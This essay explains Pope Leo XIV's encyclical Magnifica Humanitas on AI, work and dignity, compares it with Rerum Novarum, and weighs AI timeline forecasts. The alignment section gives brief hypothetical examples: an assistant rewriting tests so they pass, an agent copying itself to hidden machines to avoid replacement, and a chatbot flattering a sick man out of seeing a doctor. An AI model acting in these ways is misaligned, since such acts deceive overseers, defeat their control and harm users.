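# Pope Leo XIV on AI, Work and Human Dignity, and How This Sits with Fears of AI Catastrophe

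## Catholic social teaching and two kinds of worry about AI

Pope Leo XIV became head of the Catholic Church in May 2025 and published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. It is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on capital, labour and the condition of workers. The Holy See Press Office's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), mentions the anniversary and little else. Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on society, work and the economy, dates from *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV uses this teaching, which the Vatican also calls the Social Doctrine of the Church, to judge AI.

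People who study AI disagree about which of its dangers deserve the most effort. Some work on harms that are already happening, such as job losses and unfair treatment by software. Others fear that future systems could kill vast numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Leo treats AI mainly as a threat to workers, the poor and human dignity, which puts him closer to the first group.

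### What an encyclical is and how far it binds

An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. At first, popes wrote encyclicals only to bishops. *What is a papal encyclical?* (Adibuah, 2026) traces how the readership grew from *Rerum Novarum* onwards, until John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* (1963) established the practice of writing to everyone of good will. The wider readership matters for a letter about AI because most of the people who build the technology owe the pope no obedience, so he can only try to persuade them.

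Recent popes have written few encyclicals, so a modern pope's choice of subject, especially for his first, is a fair sign of what he thinks is urgent. By Adibuah's count, Francis wrote four, Benedict XVI three and John Paul II fourteen, whereas Leo XIII wrote 88, including eleven about the rosary.

The letter has real but limited authority for Catholics. It belongs to what the Church calls the ordinary magisterium, the pope's everyday teaching. It is not normally a statement *ex cathedra*, the rare solemn act by which a pope defines a doctrine infallibly. Adibuah's modern examples of such acts are the definitions of the Immaculate Conception in 1854 and the Assumption in 1950. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, sets out how Catholics should respond to each kind of teaching. They owe the assent of faith to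 what the Church infallibly declares to be revealed by God. They must firmly hold truths that it teaches definitively because they are closely connected with revelation. They owe a "religious submission of will and intellect" to teaching that is not definitive, which includes most of what popes write in encyclicals. In practice, Adibuah explains, a Catholic starts by presuming that the pope is right.

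Nor does every sentence in an encyclical weigh the same. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz, in an essay that Boston College hosts, separated the doctrine in papal texts from the theological reflection around it, and complained that readers often give the reflection a doctrinal status it lacks. *Donum Veritatis* allows for a further difference in paragraph 24. When the Church enters a live debate, its teaching may mix firm principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and some documents of this practical kind have had deficiencies. (The Congregation adds that nobody should conclude from this that the Church's practical judgments are habitually wrong.)

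AI raises questions of both doctrine and prediction. The equal worth of every person is settled Catholic doctrine, but any figure for how many clerical jobs AI will remove by 2030 is a forecast, which a Catholic economist may dispute in good conscience. The same holds for estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A pope has no special knowledge of that probability, and he does not settle it by emphasizing the risk or by staying silent about it.

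Popes also teach in less authoritative forms. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal documents by authority and puts encyclicals well above addresses, which include speeches, homilies and audiences. Adibuah's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* also counts special messages as addresses. Leo's speech to the cardinals on 10 May 2025, in which he first named AI as a challenge to "human dignity, justice, and labor", therefore has less authority than *Magnifica Humanitas*, though it still has some. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that a pope's intention shows in the type of document, his manner of speaking and how often he repeats a doctrine. By that standard, a point Leo makes in ten speeches carries more weight than one he makes once. The categories also overlap, as the Church Life Journal's *A Very Short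 Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* concedes, so the ranking is only a guide.

A note from a Vatican department, or dicastery, ranks below an encyclical because the pope is not its author. The main example on AI is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), in which the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education compare artificial and human intelligence. Two cardinals signed it, and Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, two weeks before its release, according to *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, a report from the United States bishops' conference. Under *Donum Veritatis*, the pope's express approval gives a text from the doctrinal department a share in his ordinary teaching authority, which it would not have as the work of officials alone.

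### The principles

The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* moves from general teaching to particular problems. According to a guide by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the first chapter covers how the Church reads its times, the second covers the principles of social teaching, and the third covers technology and power. Later chapters cover truth, work and freedom, and then war, before a theological conclusion. The principles occupy paragraphs 48 to 85. The AI examples below illustrate what each principle would draw attention to.

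Leo's argument rests on human dignity, and he distinguishes four senses of the word, as the Vatican's doctrinal department did in its 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita*. Moral dignity concerns how people use their freedom. An engineer who knowingly builds a voice-cloning tool for swindling pensioners diminishes his own moral dignity, not theirs. Social dignity concerns the conditions in which people live, and a family that cannot rent a flat because screening software wrongly flagged them has lost some of it. Existential dignity concerns whether a person can find their own life worth living. An illustrator who sees no point in her craft once a machine can imitate it may lose this even if she keeps her income.

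Ontological dignity is the worth that every human being has simply by existing. Failure, poverty or lack of ability cannot reduce it, and neither can an AI system that outscores a person on every examination. The other senses of dignity depend on this one. Squalor and despair count as wrongs, not just misfortunes, because the people who suffer them keep their full worth. The doctrine also has practical value as machines improve quickly, because Leo does not have to explain what happens to human worth when software becomes more intelligent and productive, as he would if he based that worth on intelligence or productivity. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development grounds this dignity in the belief that human beings are the image of God, and holds that they have inviolable rights without distinction.

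The common good is the set of social conditions that allow people, individually and in groups, to flourish. It includes things that everyone uses and no one owns, such as trust in recorded evidence. If fake video becomes so cheap to make that no one believes any video, everyone is worse off, including people no forger has targeted.

The universal destination of goods is the Catholic principle that the earth's goods are for everyone, so private property, though legitimate, carries duties towards others. AI companies have trained their models on the writing and pictures of millions of people, and the principle bears on how widely those companies should share the gains. It does not by itself settle whether they should share them through a tax, a licence fee or free access.

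Under the principle of subsidiarity, higher authorities should support families, towns, associations and other smaller communities, and leave to them what they can do themselves. On this view, a school should have a say in whether its pupils learn from an AI tutor, and neither a ministry nor a software vendor should decide it alone. Higher authorities should also take on tasks that exceed any small community's means, such as testing whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

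Solidarity, which is both a principle and a virtue, means taking responsibility for the good of others because people depend on one another. Someone in Milan who uses a chatbot depends on workers elsewhere who labelled its training examples, whether or not he knows they exist, and solidarity means caring about their working conditions.

Social justice concerns the fairness of institutions as well as of individual dealings. A hiring program trained on decades of records in which employers hired men can apply the same rule to every applicant and still shut most women out of a trade, even if no recruiter intended it.

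The last principle is the preferential option for the poor, which holds that a choice should be judged first by what it does to the most vulnerable. A government applying it to an AI system that detects welfare fraud would consider the claimants the system will wrongly accuse before the money it will save. This principle explains more than any of the others which effects of AI Leo considers first.

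### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that AI is causing now or will soon cause, such as job loss, exploitation, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives examples of both. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* dates the second edition to 3 February 2026 and notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. On jobs, the German news site heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that early signs suggested overall employment might not fall, but demand for entry-level staff in creative professions was already declining. A graduate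 who cannot find a first job as a copywriter is an example of present harm. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights biological weapons, which are an example of catastrophic risk. An AI system that guided a small group through making a pathogen able to start a pandemic could kill millions of people.

The two kinds of worry differ more in scale and evidence than in timing. A pandemic that someone engineers with existing software could begin next month, and automation may go on displacing workers for decades. Researchers can find and interview the victims of present harms. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so the case for preventing one rests on argument, laboratory tests and smaller incidents. If one did happen, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake.

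Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims and values that their makers or users intend. It is difficult because engineers train a large model on data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something other than what they meant. For instance, a programming assistant rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests. Even when the intention is clear, it can be hard to decide, for example, whether a system should go ahead or refuse when it cannot reach a goal without some risk of harm, a case that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) raises.

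If alignment fails in a powerful AI system, people fear a loss of control, in which the system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's computers might find that the staff intend to replace it and copy itself to machines they do not know about. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess such threats, though definitions of "loss of control" differ a good deal, even between official documents.

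Neither idea is only about catastrophe. A chatbot that flatters a sick man out of seeing a doctor is badly aligned, but the harm is an ordinary, present-day one. In the pathogen example, by contrast, the system may be doing exactly what its users ask. According to the guide from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, Leo holds that AI, which lacks experiences, values and feelings, cannot and should not assume supremacy over human intelligence. Researchers who fear loss of control would agree that it should not, but they would reject the "cannot", at least if it refers to what machines are able to do rather than to their moral standing.

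### Who has pressed each concern

Two research communities have formed around these worries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the usual labels, "AI ethics" for people who concentrate on immediate effects and "AI safety" for those who concentrate on existential threats to humanity. Alignment research is sometimes classed as a third camp and sometimes as a branch of one of the others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mainly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Outside the universities, trade unions and civil rights groups have focused mostly on present harms. Warnings of catastrophe have come largely from computer scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and from some staff of the companies that build the most capable models.

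*Mind the Gap!*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, measured this division. It found that researchers connect mostly with others on their own side and that links between the two fields are fragile. But people from both sides contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026). They include Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, whose best-known work concerns what AI does to people today.

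Part of the disagreement is over what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two ways of running the field. If safety means preventing harm from AI systems, a project on biased lending software competes on its merits with a project on rogue agents. If it means preventing only future catastrophe, the lending project automatically gets lower priority, and politicians seeking advice on safety no longer hear from those who know most about present harms. This argument is about a definition and would hold however likely a catastrophe turned out to be, but it shows how a choice of words can shift money and influence.

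Catholic social teaching does not clearly give priority to either present harms or catastrophe. The principles of the common good and ontological dignity are not limited to harms already under way, and a catastrophe would destroy every good they protect. The preferential option for the poor is a reason to put people who are suffering now first, but the poor would also have the least protection in a pandemic. Popes, legislatures and newspapers have limited attention, so the two concerns may compete for it. Critics of catastrophe warnings argue that they draw attention away from present harms, and someone who fears extinction could object that an encyclical on work and dignity draws attention away from that risk. But the two concerns may also reinforce each other. People whom Leo alarms about jobs may become readier to listen to warnings about losing control of AI, and rules written for one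 danger may restrain the other.

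## The choice of the name Leo and the comparison with the industrial revolution

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Robert Prevost told the cardinals why he had taken the name Leo XIV. The Vatican's newspaper printed the address as *Christ our Hope* (Leo XIV, 2025). Most of it was not about technology. He thanked the cardinals, mourned Francis and asked them to renew their commitment to the Second Vatican Council. He also highlighted several themes from *Evangelii Gaudium*, Francis's 2013 letter on spreading the Gospel, including care for "the least and the rejected" and dialogue with the contemporary world. He then explained his choice of name, which he presented as a way of continuing on the same path.

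Leo XIV said he had "different reasons" for choosing the name but gave only the main one, which was that Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution. (The social question was the nineteenth century's name for the poverty and class conflict that came with industry.) He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that challenge human dignity, justice and labour. He did not mention extinction or machines escaping control, but he was a new pope and said only that one sentence about AI, so it would be unreasonable to read much into the omission.

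A year later, in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) compared himself directly with "the earlier 'Leo'". He recalled the factory workers, uprooted families and new forms of poverty that his predecessor had seen, and he called AI "a transformation of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences". If the consequences are greater, the remedies of 1891 may be inadequate, so it matters what those remedies were and what they depended on.

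### What Leo XIII argued in 1891

Leo XIII began *Rerum Novarum* by arguing that workers had lost their protection when the guilds were abolished in the previous century and nothing replaced them. Each labourer was left to face his employer and "the greed of unchecked competition" alone. Trade had also passed into a few hands, and he wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

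The socialists of Leo XIII's day wanted to hand private property over to the state or local authorities. He thought this would hurt the workers first. If a labourer buys a plot of land with his savings, the land is his wages in another form, so abolishing private land takes those wages from him. Leo also argued that human beings, unlike animals, can plan for the future and need something lasting to plan with. A man who clears and tills a field has put his own labour into it. The family is older than any state, and a father must be able to provide for his children. If nobody could gain from effort or talent, Leo warned, "the sources of wealth themselves would run dry".

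Leo XIII, however, separated the right to possess money from the right to use it as one pleases. He took from Thomas Aquinas the view that people should treat their possessions as common to all when others are in need. Once an owner has met his own needs and kept up a way of life that suits his position, he has a duty to give from what remains. This is an early and fairly mild form of the universal destination of goods. Except in extreme cases, Leo classed the duty as one of charity, which human law does not enforce, though an owner who neglected it would still answer to God.

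Leo XIII rejected the view that a wage is fair whenever both sides freely agree to it. He argued that work is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a worker's strength belongs to him, and if that were all, he could accept any wage or none. But it is also necessary because he lives on what he earns. Everyone has a duty to preserve his own life, Leo argued, and therefore a natural right to what he needs to do so, which a poor man can get only by working. A wage too low to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner" is therefore unjust even if the worker agrees to it. On this view, a miner who accepts less because he would otherwise go hungry is "the victim of force and injustice".

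Leo XIII hoped workers would have more than subsistence. A man who earned enough to keep his wife and children in comfort could save and buy a little land. Leo wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners, partly because this would narrow the gap between great wealth and poverty without confiscating property.

Leo XIII gave the state a larger role than defenders of free contract would have liked. It must step in when any class suffers a harm that nothing else can prevent, for example when employers set excessive hours or give children work unfit for their age, but it must go no further than the remedy requires. For hours and factory hygiene, he preferred boards for each trade, with the state stepping in only if needed. He gave two reasons for protecting workers in particular. The first is that the rich have other ways of shielding themselves and the poor do not, which anticipates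 the preferential option for the poor. The second is that "it is only by the labor of working men that States grow rich", so justice requires that workers share in the result.

He also defended unions. He argued that people have a natural right to form associations, and that a state that forbade them would contradict the principle of its own existence, because states also arise from the human tendency to live in society. He thought unions could keep funds for sickness, accident and old age, settle disputes through committees and try to secure a steady supply of work. He wanted Catholics to form their own because he suspected that secret leaders hostile to Christianity ran many of the others. He was unenthusiastic about strikes, which he said damaged trade and often turned violent, and he wanted the law to prevent them by dealing with their causes, such as long hours and low pay.

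Some of this has aged badly, such as Leo XIII's opinion that a woman is "by nature fitted for home-work". But his social argument depends on the claim that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital", which he made in reply to those who thought the classes were natural enemies. He meant it as a plea for peace, and it was also true of the economy in 1891.

### The living wage in Australia

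Later popes treated *Rerum Novarum* as the start of a tradition. Pius XI marked its fortieth anniversary with *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), and John Paul II its hundredth with *Centesimus Annus* (1991). The effect of *Rerum Novarum* on law outside the Church is harder to establish, as a well-known Australian case shows.

In 1906 the Australian parliament placed an excise duty on farm machinery and exempted manufacturers whose labour conditions a court found "fair and reasonable". Parliament did not define the phrase, so the task fell to Henry Bournes Higgins, president of the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration. According to a lecture published by the Australian Catholic University (2017), Higgins received 112 applications for exemption, chose Hugh McKay's harvester factory as a test case and spent 20 days hearing it. He heard workers' wives describe what it cost to run a home.

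Higgins refused to treat the market rate as the fair rate. He reasoned that if parliament had wanted the market rate, it could have left wages to the usual unequal bargaining between employers seeking profits and men who needed to eat. The only standard he could think of was the normal needs of an average employee living in a civilised community. He invited the barristers to propose another, and they could not. A firm had to meet this standard regardless of its profits. Unskilled men had been earning at most six shillings a day. Higgins set the wage at seven, which the Parliamentary Education Office's *Harvester Judgement* describes as enough to keep a man, his wife and three children in "frugal comfort".

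Higgins's judgment clearly resembles *Rerum Novarum*. Both Higgins and Leo XIII rejected free agreement as the test of a wage and started from need, and an early English translation of the encyclical has the phrase "reasonable and frugal comfort". According to The Catholic Weekly's *The papal encyclical that helped set Australia’s national wage*, former Australian prime minister Bob Hawke felt on rereading the judgment that he was looking at a rephrasing of the encyclical. But Higgins was a Protestant, the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman, and the idea was already circulating in Australia. A history by Australia's Fair Work Commission cites statements of it by the president of a New South Wales arbitration court in 1888 and by the Queensland politician Samuel Griffith in 1890. Higgins wrote in 1916 that his court had drawn its principles "from the storehouse of justice and humanity".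 The evidence supports little more than that the encyclical may well have given him some of his wording, and that it lent weight to an idea he could have found at home.

McKay refused to pay the duty after the ruling, and in 1908 the High Court struck down the statute because it regulated labour under the guise of a tax. The ruling's principle still became the basis of the country's minimum wage for the next 70 years, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Harvester judgement*. Its benefits went to white men. Courts set a lower minimum for women, reasoning that they did not usually have to support a family.

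### A letter that came late, and one that came early

Near the end of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote that "the events of one century are wonderfully like those of another". Leo XIV's choice of name relies on a likeness of this kind between the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, and in some respects the two are alike.

Leo XIII wrote more than a century after industrialisation began in Britain, and the worst period for British wages was over by then. In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Had pay kept up with output, it would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1840. Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830, while the famous inventions were spreading.

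Owners did much better. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. But between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90 per cent.

Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845. In Allen's explanation, new machinery made capital more valuable and raised profits, and the owners saved and invested much of their gains. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages grew along with productivity. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen examined Clark's data and did not find them an improvement.

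If Allen is right, British wages had been catching up for about fifty years when *Rerum Novarum* appeared, so the letter cannot have caused the recovery. It was less late for much of Catholic Europe, which industrialised after Britain. Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he has a better chance than Leo XIII of influencing laws and contracts before they are settled. But he also has much less evidence to go on, because many of AI's effects on work have yet to appear, whereas Leo XIII could describe factories that had stood for generations.

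By Allen's figures, technology did raise wages in the end, but a whole generation of workers after 1800 saw almost none of the gain. That is a problem for anyone who answers the pope by pointing out that wages eventually rise.

Private power also links the two periods. In paragraph 5 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV observes that private firms hold most of the power over the new technology. The position was broadly the same in 1891, when Leo XIII complained of a party that "holds power because it holds wealth", controls the sources of supply and has influence in government.

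Such firms are now harder for a state to oversee. McKay's factory stood in Victoria, where a judge could question its owner and hear from its workers' wives. An AI company can serve offices in Melbourne from data centres on another continent, and a government that wants to know what the newest model can do may have to ask the people who built it. The difference is one of degree, since McKay lost before Higgins but defeated the law in the High Court a year later, and AI companies still depend on governments for land, electricity connections and enforceable contracts.

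### If employers no longer need workers

A strike works because the employer loses money while the machines stand idle. Leo XIII disliked strikes, but the unions he wanted would have had little bargaining power without the possibility of one. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, employers would lose little from a strike. If an insurance company's claims handlers walked out, for example, its software would keep paying claims. The argument that workers deserve a share because only their labour makes states rich would also fail, because its premise would be false.

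Other parts of *Rerum Novarum* would still apply under full automation. The case for a just wage starts from each person's right to what they need to live. Wages could no longer satisfy that right, but people without jobs would still have it. The argument from dignity does not depend on employment either. Leo XIII based the dignity of workers on the soul, and he thought rich and poor were equal in that respect. Leo XIV, speaking at the launch, denied that anyone can be reduced "to productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data".

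The 1891 letter doesn't give a good account of how people without wages would get an income. Its most useful suggestion is wide ownership. If most households held shares in the companies that own the machines, they could live on the dividends. But Leo XIII expected workers to buy property out of their pay, which people without pay cannot do. Someone would have to give them the shares or tax the owners to support them. He warned that the state would be "unjust and cruel" if it taxed more than is fair, and he had no reason to ask what would be fair in an economy where a few firms received most of the income. A Catholic who favours heavy redistribution could reply that Leo XIII made sharing a matter of justice in extreme cases, and that mass unemployment with no prospect of work is surely one. That seems the more natural reading, though he never had to consider such a case.

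Workers in democracies would also keep their votes, and voters can tax a company even if its staff have nothing to gain by striking. Workers would not all lose the power to strike at once. Electricians and nurses would keep it for as long as robots could not do their jobs, and the main forecasts of very capable AI are largely about desk work.

### Two forecasts of when AI could do most desk work

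Informed people disagree by decades about when this might happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at prediction. The institute asked them about AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

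The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts also compared AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that it would matter about as much as electricity and a 24 per cent chance that it would matter about as much as agriculture.

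Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave far earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without it. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

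Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, which tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Simple extensions of several current trends gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published in a hurry, warned of possible errors in the modelling and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had gone wrong.

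The date of the survey explains some of the gap between the two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel about six months before the METR estimate. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, one of Anthropic's models had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Differences of definition do not explain the gap. The AI Futures Project sets the higher bar, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, but still expects it to be met sooner.

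Other forecasters have since moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that there are many sceptics.

The panel's median dates look too late on this evidence, but 2027 is not necessarily right. The METR estimate concerns research at one company, and AI that can do an accountant's work does not replace accountants until clients and regulators accept it, which could take years.

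The panel's dates fit the comparison with the industrial revolution. Sixteen years passed between *Rerum Novarum* and Higgins's ruling. Sixteen years after *Magnifica Humanitas* is 2042, eight years before the experts' median date. Unions would have time to organise, and a court could try out a principle that survived even after the ruling was overturned on appeal, as happened in Australia. For most of that time employers would still need their staff, so workers could bargain much as Leo XIII expected them to. An expert who takes seriously the one-in-four chance of a date before 2039 has less reason to rely on the comparison.

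If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the comparison fits badly. AI could be able to do all office work within two years of the encyclical, before most parliaments had passed a law in response, and office workers might lose their bargaining power before they had thought to use it. They also could not count on wages recovering as they did after 1840. In Allen's account, pay recovered as investment caught up with technology, in an economy that still needed people to run the machines. Machines that run themselves might never raise wages in this way.

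Worries about work and control would also arrive together, because the same systems would cause both. Lifland and colleagues are more concerned about control, since they think the companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and they want a pause. Leo XIII closed his own letter by urging everyone to act at once, in case the evil should "become through delay absolutely beyond remedy". He was too pessimistic about Britain, where wages had been rising for half a century, but his warning would suit 2027 better.

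## What the 2026 encyclical asks for workers facing automation

Leo XIV, unlike Leo XIII, cannot assume that employers will keep needing workers. He responds in the fourth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, mainly in paragraphs 148 to 169. He wants governments and employers to keep paid work within everyone's reach and to plan for automation before jobs disappear. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely only on cash payments to support the people machines replace. He does not ask anyone to stop automating, and he welcomes machines that spare people dangerous or repetitive tasks.

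### Why work matters beyond the pay

Leo thinks people who stopped working would lose much more than money. In paragraph 148 he mentions using one's abilities, supporting a family and building with others "something that no one could achieve alone". His reason is partly religious, since he believes God made people in his own image and their work in some way continues God's. In paragraph 149 he describes work as a normal path to maturity and personal fulfilment.

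Most of this comes from *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II's encyclical on work. He had worked in a quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland. John Paul distinguished the objective side of work, which is the techniques and the product, from the subjective side, which is the person who does it. He held that work gets its dignity mainly from the person, so a cleaner's work has the same basic dignity as a surgeon's. He also gave labour priority over capital, because machines and buildings are the results of earlier labour.

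John Paul's distinction helps explain why Leo is uneasy about automation even when the customer notices no difference. If an AI system settles an insurance claim as well as a claims handler would, the objective result is the same, but nobody has exercised judgment, learned anything or earned a colleague's trust by settling it. John Paul called technology an ally that could become almost an enemy, for example when it took away people's jobs or all their satisfaction in them.

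John Paul called work "probably the essential key" to the social question. Leo drops the "probably" in paragraph 148 of the encyclical, though he kept it when he quoted the sentence in *Dilexi Te*, his 2025 letter on love for the poor, as a collection of his remarks by the Catholic organisation Opus Dei shows. He may only have been shortening the quotation, but much of what follows depends on employment being essential.

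Leo writes in paragraph 149 that financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies but "cannot become the sole response", because the goal is for each person to live with dignity through their own work. He takes this from Francis's *Laudato Si'* (2015). He gives a fuller reason in paragraph 154, warning that a technically advanced society that offered jobs to only a small fraction of its people would expose the rest to "forced inactivity", without responsibilities or daily tasks. If software replaced a 50-year-old claims handler and the government paid her old salary for life, on Leo's view she would still have lost something, because nobody at work would depend on her any more.

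### Worse jobs and fewer jobs

Workers who keep their jobs may also suffer. In paragraph 150 Leo quotes *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, which argues that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines. The note says AI can "de-skill workers, subject them to automated surveillance" and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. A helpline technician who used to diagnose faults herself might end up reading out a program's suggestions while the program times her pauses. After a few years she may no longer be able to diagnose faults alone, which would make her cheaper to replace and less attractive to other employers.

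There is a little evidence that AI has not reduced workloads so far. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that found that people who use AI in their jobs work 90 minutes more a day than people who do not. This doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's day, since busy people may be quicker to try it. Leo's remedy is to center the design of systems on the person and "not solely on performance".

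Paragraph 151 is about unemployment, which John Paul had called an evil that becomes a social disaster when it is widespread. Leo agrees that mass unemployment especially requires the state to act. He adds that in some contexts people have a "legitimate fear of a significant and rapid contraction in available jobs", but gives no date or number. He is more definite about inequality. He thinks many sectors are already unequal, with very high pay for a few specialists and falling wages for many others.

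Paragraph 152 comes closest to a prohibition. "The pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs", Leo writes, because a human being is an end and not a means. The words "greater" and "systematically" leave room for exceptions. A company that cuts staff to avoid bankruptcy is not pursuing greater profits, and one that closes a single obsolete department is not obviously sacrificing jobs systematically. The sentence applies most clearly to a profitable company whose managers regard every employee as a cost to eliminate. Leo also calls the protection of employment "the general rule", which suggests he expects some exceptions.

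Leo thinks different countries need different policies. In paragraph 153, he writes that rich societies automate "rapidly and chaotically", while much of the world combines partial technology with underpaid labour. He wants national and local solutions that involve the bodies between the individual and the state, in keeping with subsidiarity. The tools he lists include "progressive redistribution and new rights of access to essential goods", though he does not explain what those rights would be.

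### What Leo asks governments, employers and unions to do

Leo writes in paragraph 155 that unions, cooperatives and welfare organisations did much to improve labour law after *Rerum Novarum*, but are "no longer sufficient by themselves". He blames AI, the new organisation of markets, and competition that takes little account of its social effects. He wants political leaders, unions, businesses and scientists to develop shared rules quickly, including international ones. He also wants unions to be open to new kinds of employment and to represent the people in them.

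Organised labour in the United States took the encyclical as support. In O'Connell's *AFL-CIO president* (2026), Liz Shuler, who leads the country's largest union federation, says her first reaction was that the trade union movement could have written it.

In paragraph 156 Leo argues that it is too late to act once jobs have gone. He asks for three things:

- Employers should accompany every introduction of automation or AI with "verifiable measures to protect the employment, retraining and participation of workers".
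- Public policy should make training and changes of job accessible to everyone, so that individuals do not bear the whole cost of adapting.
- Companies should include the quality and dignity of work among their indicators of success.

"Verifiable" is a demanding standard because it means someone outside management must be able to check whether a company did what it promised.

Leo would not simply let firms automate and have the state compensate the losers. He argues in paragraph 162 that justice applies to every stage of economic activity, not only after wealth has been produced. He approves of taxes that ask more of the rich, but thinks they come too late if they are the only remedy. He also distrusts the promise that growth will reach the poor "eventually", and wants it to include them from the outset. In paragraph 160 he warns that income from capital may replace income from labour. This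 resembles the problem that *Rerum Novarum* left unsolved, of how people would live if owners of machines no longer had to pay wages.

In paragraph 164, Leo adds criteria for the economy as a whole. When algorithms influence hiring, credit or access to services, people must be able to understand the decisions and contest them. Societies should pair innovation with investment in skills, infrastructure and essential services. Governments should use taxes, social protection and industrial policy to correct concentrations of wealth and power. Leo denies that these criteria hold innovation back.

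He ends this part of the chapter with families and the young. He thinks insecure work especially harms people starting out, because a first job is where many form friendships, learn responsibility and discover what they are good at. The state, he says, should promote employment where it is lacking and defend it in a crisis. In paragraph 169 he asks for stable jobs, time for rest, affordable retraining and "realistic paths for entry into the workforce".

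### A company with 100 support staff

Suppose a profitable software company spends $5 million a year employing 100 people to answer customers' questions. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could do the same work for $1 million. The managers plan to dismiss all 100 workers and save $4 million a year.

Under paragraph 156, the company would need a plan that outsiders could check, and staff would have to help make it, before any dismissal notices went out. Perhaps they agree that 30 people will stay to handle difficult cases, 40 will retrain for vacancies elsewhere in the company, and 30 will leave with a year's pay and a paid training course. The company would then spend $1.5 million a year on the remaining support staff and $1 million on the AI agents. Its annual saving would fall from $4 million to $2.5 million, and severance pay would take another $1.5 million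 out of the first year's saving. The retrained employees would add little cost, because the company would have had to pay someone to fill those vacancies anyway.

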